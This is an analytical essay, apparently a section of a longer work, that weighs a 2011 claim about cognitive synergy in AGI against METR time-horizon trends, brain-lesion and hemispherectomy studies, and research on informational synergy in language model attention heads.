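The index has the weaknesses of any average. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which used the index to study academic research on AI, points out that it reduces a profile of many abilities to one number. Epoch warns that narrow models may score low even if they are very capable in their own field. A funder using the index to compare a narrow model with a part-built AGI could therefore underrate the narrow model, which is the opposite of the error Goertzel and Wigmore feared.

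### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50 percent time horizon, the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

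METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times professionals took in successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours would give two hours. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Models then attempt every task several times, passing or failing each time. METR wants each task to be one connected piece of work, and counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

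For each model, METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a post on its modeling assumptions, gives the formula as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If h is two hours and β is 1, the predictions are:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 99% |
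| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same model has an 80 percent horizon of only half an hour. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours at 50 percent and a little over one hour at 80 percent.

A horizon describes an average over varied tasks. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model.

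### The trend

The first five estimates below come from METR's January announcement of a larger task set (METR, 2026), and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
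| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a modeling mistake and lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the January figures for the latest models are slightly high.

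From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, so it slightly more than tripled each year. Growth since then has been faster. With the new task set, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's November 2026 update found that the exponential trend was continuing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

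### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. By early 2026 it was running out of the harder tasks. Its January revision had increased the set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

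The best models' horizons then depended heavily on details of the analysis. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its record. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50 percent at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon from 12 hours to about seven.

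When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In a March post, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR staff member had expected this problem and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's main response was to build harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others are more open-ended.

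METR is also trying a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon", which is described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human work costs about $2,500 per 1 percent gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. With a pass mark of 2 percent, all of them would have failed and the difference between them would have been hidden.

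### Whether the human times can bear the weight

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The times are also noisy, and METR estimates that 80 percent of them fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

Errors of this kind affect the horizons much more than the trend. If everyone METR timed were twice as slow as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, while the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have underestimated the length of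 those tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

Equal ratios of time may not be equal amounts of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

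### One family of skills

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons in other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do programming tasks that take people a couple of hours, but its horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, so it would have had little chance of passing Wozniak's test.

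In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the graph covers only software and that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, since these systems' main weakness is unreliability. He adds that Mythos was close to trend on the broader ECI even when its time horizon caused alarm. METR accepts the objection about the range of tasks, but replies that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, so it expects the same at higher success rates. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

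Real work is also messier than a test. METR says its horizons are closer to what a new hire could do than what someone familiar with a project could. It also says models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons than forecasters have projected from the METR and ECI trends.

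The best data of this kind are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October. Growth was rapid, but two hours is about a twentieth of a working week. Extending the curves well beyond the data gives 80 percent horizons of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which fits Naam's observation that reliable performance has improved much more slowly. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves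 models to users.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

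### No mark for human level

Neither scale has a point labeled human level. Epoch's units are set by two AI models, while METR's are based on the time people take to do tasks. But people can do tasks of every length on METR's scale, whether they take a minute or a year.

Any percentage therefore depends on the chosen endpoint. Suppose AI started at GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and has now reached a 40-hour week. Measured in doublings, it has come 82 percent of the way to a working month, or 63 percent of the way to a working year. Measured in hours, a 40-hour week is only 2 percent of a working year. We can't determine from METR's data which of these figures is right. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many readers took the graph to mean AGI within five years, when it provided little evidence about AGI except against the most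 aggressive forecasts.

Models with the highest scores on a scale can also fall short of human employees. Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work, including the two with the highest ECI scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What smooth trends imply

Neither scale shows the single large jump that Goertzel predicted, but averaging can hide smaller jumps. If a hundred tasks each went from impossible to easy overnight, on a hundred different dates, the average would rise smoothly. A smooth average is therefore evidence against most abilities arriving at once, but it doesn't rule out several abilities in one small area arriving together.

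The choice of axis matters even more. In the earlier toy model of a synergetic system, each new component multiplied performance by about 3.3. If engineers added one component a year, performance would form a straight line on a logarithmic graph and double about every seven months, as in METR's original trend. On a linear axis, the same trend looks like years of near failure followed by a surge, because horizons went from a few minutes in 2023 to about a week in 2026. A system that performs much worse when parts are missing could therefore show exponential growth as engineers add those parts.

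We would also see exponential growth in task length without any synergy. If a model has a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human, it has an even chance of completing a 69-minute task. Halving the error rate doubles that length. If engineers kept halving the error rate at regular intervals, task length would grow exponentially through steady improvement in a single quantity.

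So the trends don't refute cognitive synergy, but they count against the conclusion that Goertzel and Wigmore drew from it. METR's tasks ranged from seconds to days and included enough easy ones to distinguish between low-scoring models. METR could therefore measure GPT-4's improvement over its predecessors even though GPT-4's time horizon was under four minutes.

A defender of the 2011 argument could reply that these trends cover one family of skills, and that the scales don't measure the critical parts of general intelligence, which the models also lack. This reply has some merit, since a model can complete a week of well-specified programming and remember none of it the following week. But the other domains METR studied were improving too. A domain with a horizon 64 times shorter is six doublings behind, or three and a half years at seven months per doubling. Abilities that improve exponentially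 but years apart don't fit a single critical level of completeness.

Judgment is a harder case because METR has only just begun to test it. If models' evaluation designs improve a little with each generation, the smooth trend would extend to a very different skill. To show this, METR would have to publish graded scores, not just a count of useful designs.

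## What happens when parts are removed from brains and language models

Goertzel and Wigmore told AGI builders not to worry much about poor intermediate results, because two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use either. They offered no evidence about brains, but surgeons and neuropsychologists have a lot of it. Researchers have also begun to disable parts of language models to see what the models lose. In the toy model with ten components, a synergetic system with only six scored less than 1 percent, whereas people with damaged brains often keep far more of their abilities than that.

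### Damage in one place

Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented below the 2011 essay that he knew cognitive synergy well from working with brain-injured people. Damage to one small area can cause a rare symptom such as confabulation, in which a patient sincerely describes events that never happened. Poor working memory is much more common, because damage to any of several areas can cause it. Tests can reliably detect poor planning, but they rarely identify which of the processes behind planning has failed. Michael wanted simpler tasks that would separate those processes, but he recognized a problem for AGI testers, since simple tasks are also the easiest for narrow programs.

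Researchers use lesion mapping to find which brain areas matter for which abilities. They check, for each small block of tissue, whether patients with damage there score lower than patients with damage elsewhere. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and colleagues did this for g, the general factor of intelligence, in 241 patients. They found that g depended on a limited network of frontal and parietal areas and the fibers between them, not on the whole brain. *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition* (2020), which mapped abnormal metabolism instead of structural damage, also tied intelligence scores to frontal and parietal areas, though the critical regions it found were larger and more spread out.

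Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, studied 473 people whose brain damage dated from adulthood. To separate g from specific abilities such as language and memory, they treated each test score as

score = a × g + b × specific ability + e

where a and b are fixed for each test and e is everything else. If a picture-naming test had an a of 0.6 and a b of 0.5, g would account for 36 percent of the differences between people on that test, language for 25 percent and everything else for 39 percent.

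Low g was associated with damage where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and with broken connections between left frontal and temporal areas. Many of the tests use words, which may partly explain why the left hemisphere mattered so much. After the team separated out g, the maps for the specific abilities looked less alike, and several had a distinct anatomy.

The maps for language, memory and vision overlapped but also differed. If every part of the mind depended strongly on every other, damage to any essential area would lower all abilities together, and the maps would look almost the same. Some of the difference comes from the method, which treats the specific abilities as unrelated to one another. The study also included only people who had completed at least two-thirds of the tests, so it would have missed anyone too impaired to take them.

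### Two explanations of g without a general ability

An injury that lowers many scores may have damaged a single general ability. But two theories explain why people's scores rise and fall together without relying on such an ability.

Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They suggest that each test draws on several mental processes, and that many tests share some of them, especially executive processes such as controlling attention. If two tests each draw on ten equally important, unrelated processes and share four of them, their scores will correlate at 0.4.

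In this theory, shared processes can also act as bottlenecks. If a question requires both vocabulary and attention, and a person has a 90 percent chance of knowing the words but only a 50 percent chance of concentrating long enough, the chance of a right answer is 45 percent. Even a perfect vocabulary would raise it only to 50 percent. Damage to a shared process therefore lowers more scores than damage to a specialized one. This explanation fits Sozer and colleagues' maps quite well, and it doesn't require any process to help another that is stuck.

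Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is closer to cognitive synergy. It holds that abilities help one another grow during development. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to remember a story, for example, and a better memory makes it easier to pick up new words. In a simple version, each ability ends up at

level = own potential + m × (sum of the other abilities' levels)

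where m is the strength of the help. Take two abilities and an m of 0.2. Someone with potentials of 10 and 5 reaches levels of about 11.5 and 7.3. Across many people, the two levels correlate at 0.38 even if the potentials are unrelated and vary equally.

The same formula shows what happens to a mind that develops with some abilities missing. The table assumes ten equally important abilities that all help one another equally, and gives each remaining ability's level compared with its level in a complete mind.

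| Abilities present | Moderate help (m = 0.07) | Strong help (m = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 84% | 50% |
| 8 | 73% | 33% |
| 6 | 57% | 20% |

When the abilities help each other moderately, they correlate at about 0.42, roughly as people's test scores do. With strong help, they correlate at 0.92, which is far too high. Moderate help therefore fits better, and under it a person who grew up with only six of ten abilities would be badly impaired but would not collapse. But if there were a hundred abilities with the same correlation of 0.42, a person missing forty would reach only about a quarter of the usual level in the rest. The positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among people's test scores, is therefore consistent with both mild and severe dependence between abilities.

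Mutualism also gives a reason to distinguish losing an ability from never having had it. In its equations, losing one ability makes the others gradually decline. But a person who learned to read by sight doesn't forget the language after going blind.

### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy that starts there. In *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (2004), Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues followed up children who had the operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital at an average age of seven. In nearly all cases, the surgeons removed the cortex of one hemisphere but not all the deeper structures. For 53 of the children, the team had IQs or similar developmental scores from before the operation and several years after it. The general population's average on these tests is 100, and about 95 percent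 of people score between 70 and 130.

| Cause of the epilepsy | Children | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome (inflammation of one hemisphere) | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia (malformed cortex) | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Stroke or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

Across all 53 children, the mean score fell only from about 68 to 66. Eleven children lost at least 15 points, and eight gained at least 15. These figures understate what a healthy hemisphere contributes, because the surgeons removed one that was already working badly. Fewer seizures and less medication may also have raised some scores.

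How well the children functioned after surgery is a better test of what half a cortex can do. Of the 37 children with Rasmussen syndrome whom Pulsifer and colleagues followed, 11 attended ordinary school classes without extra help and another 15 did so with support. Children with cortical dysplasia had lost about as much tissue, but their mean IQ was about half as high. The condition of the remaining hemisphere may explain much of that difference.

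A larger and more recent group did worse. *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2025) covers 296 children who had one hemisphere surgically disconnected. Of these, 11 percent scored above 85 and 51 percent scored below 55. The researchers could not compare these scores with earlier ones, so it is unclear how much the surgery contributed. Children with abnormalities in the remaining hemisphere had about half the odds of a better outcome. Children whose epilepsy began later tended to do better, perhaps because their abilities had more time to develop before the seizures started.

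A person can have near-average intelligence with only one working hemisphere. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* describes three adults without a working right hemisphere whose mean IQ was 94, compared with 99 for four healthy adults. All three patients had finished high school, so they were probably among the most successful patients. They averaged 100 on verbal tasks but only 84 on perceptual tasks.

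The remaining hemisphere can take over some functions better than others. A 2026 review, *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis*, cites a series of six patients whose language reorganized completely and who all recovered a verbal IQ above 70. In a case report, Smith describes a boy who lost his right hemisphere at six months. His left hemisphere had years without seizures in which it could have taken over spatial tasks, but he was still impaired at them at ten.

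Adults can also keep their abilities after the operation. Cleveland Clinic's *Performing Hemispherectomy in Adulthood Doesn’t Compromise Seizure Freedom Rates* (2019) covers 47 patients aged 16 or over. Of the 19 who completed neuropsychological tests, 17 did as well as before or better. In a separate group of 14 adults with damage from an early stroke, mean IQ was 84 before surgery and 88 afterward.

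But most of these adults had lived with the damage since early childhood. In the Cleveland Clinic group, 76 percent had acquired it before the age of two. Ahsan Moosa, who led the study, concluded that the age at injury, not the age at surgery, determines whether language moves to the other hemisphere. Surgeons had mostly removed tissue that the brain had stopped relying on decades earlier. In one exception, a test before the operation had wrongly indicated that the patient's language was in the other hemisphere, and he had trouble producing speech afterward.

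So half a cortex can still be quite useful, at least when the remaining half is healthy and has had time to adapt. This doesn't refute the claim about missing components, because the two hemispheres have many of the same structures. Removing one is more like halving every component than like removing five out of ten.

Losing the same structure on both sides of the brain is a closer match to removing a component. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with epilepsy. Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events for the rest of his life. Yet Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. Losing one component had left most of his tested abilities intact, although he could never live independently. But he had learned language,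 arithmetic and much else before the operation, while his memory still worked.

### Information that no part has alone

Researchers who study language models often use "synergy" in a different sense from Goertzel's. For example, a lamp might have two switches, each set at random, and be on only when they are in different positions. Engineers call this rule XOR.

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
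| off | off | off |
| off | on | on |
| on | off | on |
| on | on | off |

Someone who sees only switch A has a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly whether the lamp is on, the same as someone who sees neither switch, while someone who sees both is always right. Each switch alone gives 0 bits of information about the lamp, and the two together give 1 bit. Informational synergy is information available only from several sources taken together. If the switches always moved together and the lamp followed them, seeing either switch would be enough to know whether the lamp is on, and the information would be redundant.

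Partial information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about a target into four amounts:

total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Standard information theory supplies only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts the two sources give separately. If a lamp is on only when both switches are on, the switches together give 0.81 bits about the lamp, and each alone gives 0.31. By this rule, 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.5 are synergistic. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) applies a stricter rule to the same lamp, which counts as redundant only what one can reveal without giving away either switch, and finds 0.31 bits of synergy. The amount of synergy in a system therefore depends partly on the definition.

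XOR behaves much as Goertzel and Wigmore expected a partly built AGI to behave, since one of its two inputs is useless without the other. But unlike components with cognitive synergy, the inputs don't get stuck or help each other.

### The synergistic core of a language model

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for informational synergy in models from four open families: Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2. These models process text in layers. In the first three families, the team studied the attention heads in each layer, which pick out the earlier words that are relevant to the next one. In DeepSeek's model, they studied experts, which are subnetworks that the model uses only for some words.

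The team gave the models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to a dialogue in which one character comforts another. While a model wrote its reply, they recorded the strength of each head's output at every token (a word or part of a word). For each pair of heads, they estimated how much synergistic and how much redundant information the pair's activity carried about its next activity. They then averaged these values for each head over the pairs that included it. Finally, they ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, one that ranked 90 for synergy and 20 for redundancy would get 70.

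The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and the most redundant were near the input and output. An untrained model did not show this pattern. It emerged gradually during the training of Pythia-1B, which has published snapshots from different stages. The team compares this arrangement to the human brain, where synergy is highest in areas for complex thought and redundancy is highest in areas for sensation and movement.

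They then switched heads off, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order. At each token, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed from the intact model's. The probabilities changed more when the most synergistic heads were removed first. A larger change doesn't necessarily mean a greater loss of ability, because a model can word an answer differently and still be right.

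They also tested the models on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers, this time adding random noise to part of each model instead of switching heads off. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter of the heads, less when it was in randomly chosen heads, and least when it was in redundant heads. Damaging the same number of parts can therefore harm a language model's performance a lot or rather little, depending on which parts are damaged.

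Synergy may not be the reason. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the randomly chosen ones came from anywhere in the model, so the middle layers may matter for some other reason. Disabling random heads from the same layers would help separate these explanations. Other researchers have removed middle layers with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those researchers used tasks that didn't require much integration of information. Removing the same layers and comparing the model's performance on tasks that require little integration and tasks that require a lot would test this.

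### Training the synergistic heads

In another experiment, the team trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They chose the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, and ran each version five times. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, training the synergistic half gave the best results on the MATH benchmark. It beat the random half by about 1.4 times the typical spread between runs, and the redundant half by 5 times that spread. A large ratio can still mean a small gain. If runs typically differed by half a percentage point, a ratio of 5 would mean a lead of 2.5 points.

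With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorizing, while reinforcement learning encourages skills that carry over to new problems. A model could store memorized solutions almost anywhere, but general skills may depend on the heads that combine information. This explanation is plausible, but the team also used different training problems for the two methods and tested only one small model on one subject.

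They also acknowledge that they left out the parts of each layer that may store most of a model's factual knowledge, and that they reduced each head's output, a long list of numbers, to a single number for its strength.

### When emergence is a testable claim

AI researchers often call a result emergent when a system does something that its parts can't do separately. Riedl and Rosas think this usage is too vague to dispute. They propose calling behavior emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Anyone claiming emergence would then have to state what counts as a part, what the parts are supposed to predict, over what period, and how to measure redundancy. The theory doesn't settle these choices. For example, a part of a language model could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

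One of their tests uses a measure V of the whole system, such as the error of a group's joint guess:

Ψ = information V gives about its own future − sum of the information each part gives about V's future

Suppose V provides 0.8 bits of information about its own future, and three parts provide 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits about V's future. Subtracting the parts' total from 0.8 gives a Ψ of 0.4, which suggests that the whole carries information the separate parts lack. If two parts each provided the same 0.5 bits, Ψ would be −0.2. A negative result is inconclusive because the formula subtracts shared information more than once. This kind of emergence doesn't depend on a pass mark, unlike the sudden jumps that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced to harsh scoring.

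By this standard, the experiments with attention heads are better evidence than most claims of emergence, because the team intervened in the models as well as measuring them. But their measure covers only pairs. Suppose a lamp has three switches and is on when an odd number are on. Knowing the positions of any two switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so a test of pairs would find no synergy, even though all three together determine the answer. Riedl and Rosas note that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, and a language model has hundreds of heads.

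More synergy doesn't always mean better performance. In one experiment, groups of ten AI agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but the combination did. To succeed, the agents had to share a goal as well as play different roles.

A study of people working with an AI comes closer to Goertzel's idea of synergy. People improved on their own earlier answers even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so a person who was stuck could get useful help from an AI that was also stuck. But the help was not fully mutual, because only the person adapted to the partner.

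Attention heads are a poor substitute for the components in Goertzel's 2011 argument. Those components were whole processes, such as reasoning or learning a skill, and he expected one to help when another got stuck. A head has no goal of its own, so it can't get stuck in that sense. High informational synergy between two heads means that their joint activity carries information that neither carries alone. It doesn't mean that one has helped the other get unstuck, or that either corresponds to an ability such as memory or planning.

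### Damaged systems and unfinished ones

A damaged system can do worse than one that never had the missing part. When researchers switch off an attention head, the later layers receive signals unlike any they received in training. A model trained without that head would have learned to use other signals, and engineers can often retrain a damaged model to work without the missing part. Children's brains adapt in a similar way when language moves to the other hemisphere after an injury.

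A system that loses a part can also perform better than one built without it, if the part helped to build the rest before it was lost. Molaison kept what he had learned before his operation, but a child who never formed lasting memories could not have learned the same things. Experiments that disable parts can therefore overstate or understate how badly a part-built system would perform.

Informational synergy might hide partial progress during training. Someone learning the XOR rule who has noticed only one of the two switches does no better than someone who has noticed neither, so the score doesn't show that they are halfway there. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that this explains grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, abruptly, starts to solve new ones. They predict that information in the network will shift from redundant to synergistic at that moment,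 and they cite some early evidence. If they are right, grokking would be a real case of partial progress that the score doesn't show, though on one task rather than across a whole mind.

### An experiment that would bear on the hypothesis

To test the 2011 claim directly, researchers would have to train systems with and without a component, such as vision or long-term memory, using the same data and computing budget. They should test all the systems on a broad set of tasks, including easy ones, giving partial credit. They should also disable the component in a finished system and test that system before and after retraining. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented average scores.

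| System | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80 | 80 |
| Component disabled after training | 30 | 70 |
| Component disabled, then the rest retrained | 65 | 72 |
| Trained without the component | 66 | 30 |

In outcome A, disabling the component severely impairs a finished system, but a system that never had it does fairly well. In outcome B, a finished system hardly needs the component, but a system can't develop properly without it. Someone who only disabled parts of finished systems would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

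Even with outcome B, researchers would also need to leave components out in pairs to establish synergy, as in Goertzel's 2026 plan. With ten components, they would need one complete system, ten systems missing one component and 45 missing two, or 56 in all. Training each system five times would take 280 runs. Researchers could also use the results to set the weights that Reynolds wanted for a fairer AGI score.

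The 2011 claim is mainly about systems that lack several components. There are 210 ways to remove four of ten components, so researchers would probably have to test a sample. If most of those systems could still do about half of what the complete one could, the claim would be wrong for that design. If nearly all of them failed even at easy tasks, and restoring two components together helped much more than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone, the claim would have the kind of support it now lacks. Small models would make this experiment practical, but a defender of the claim could fairly object that they have too little general intelligence to lose.
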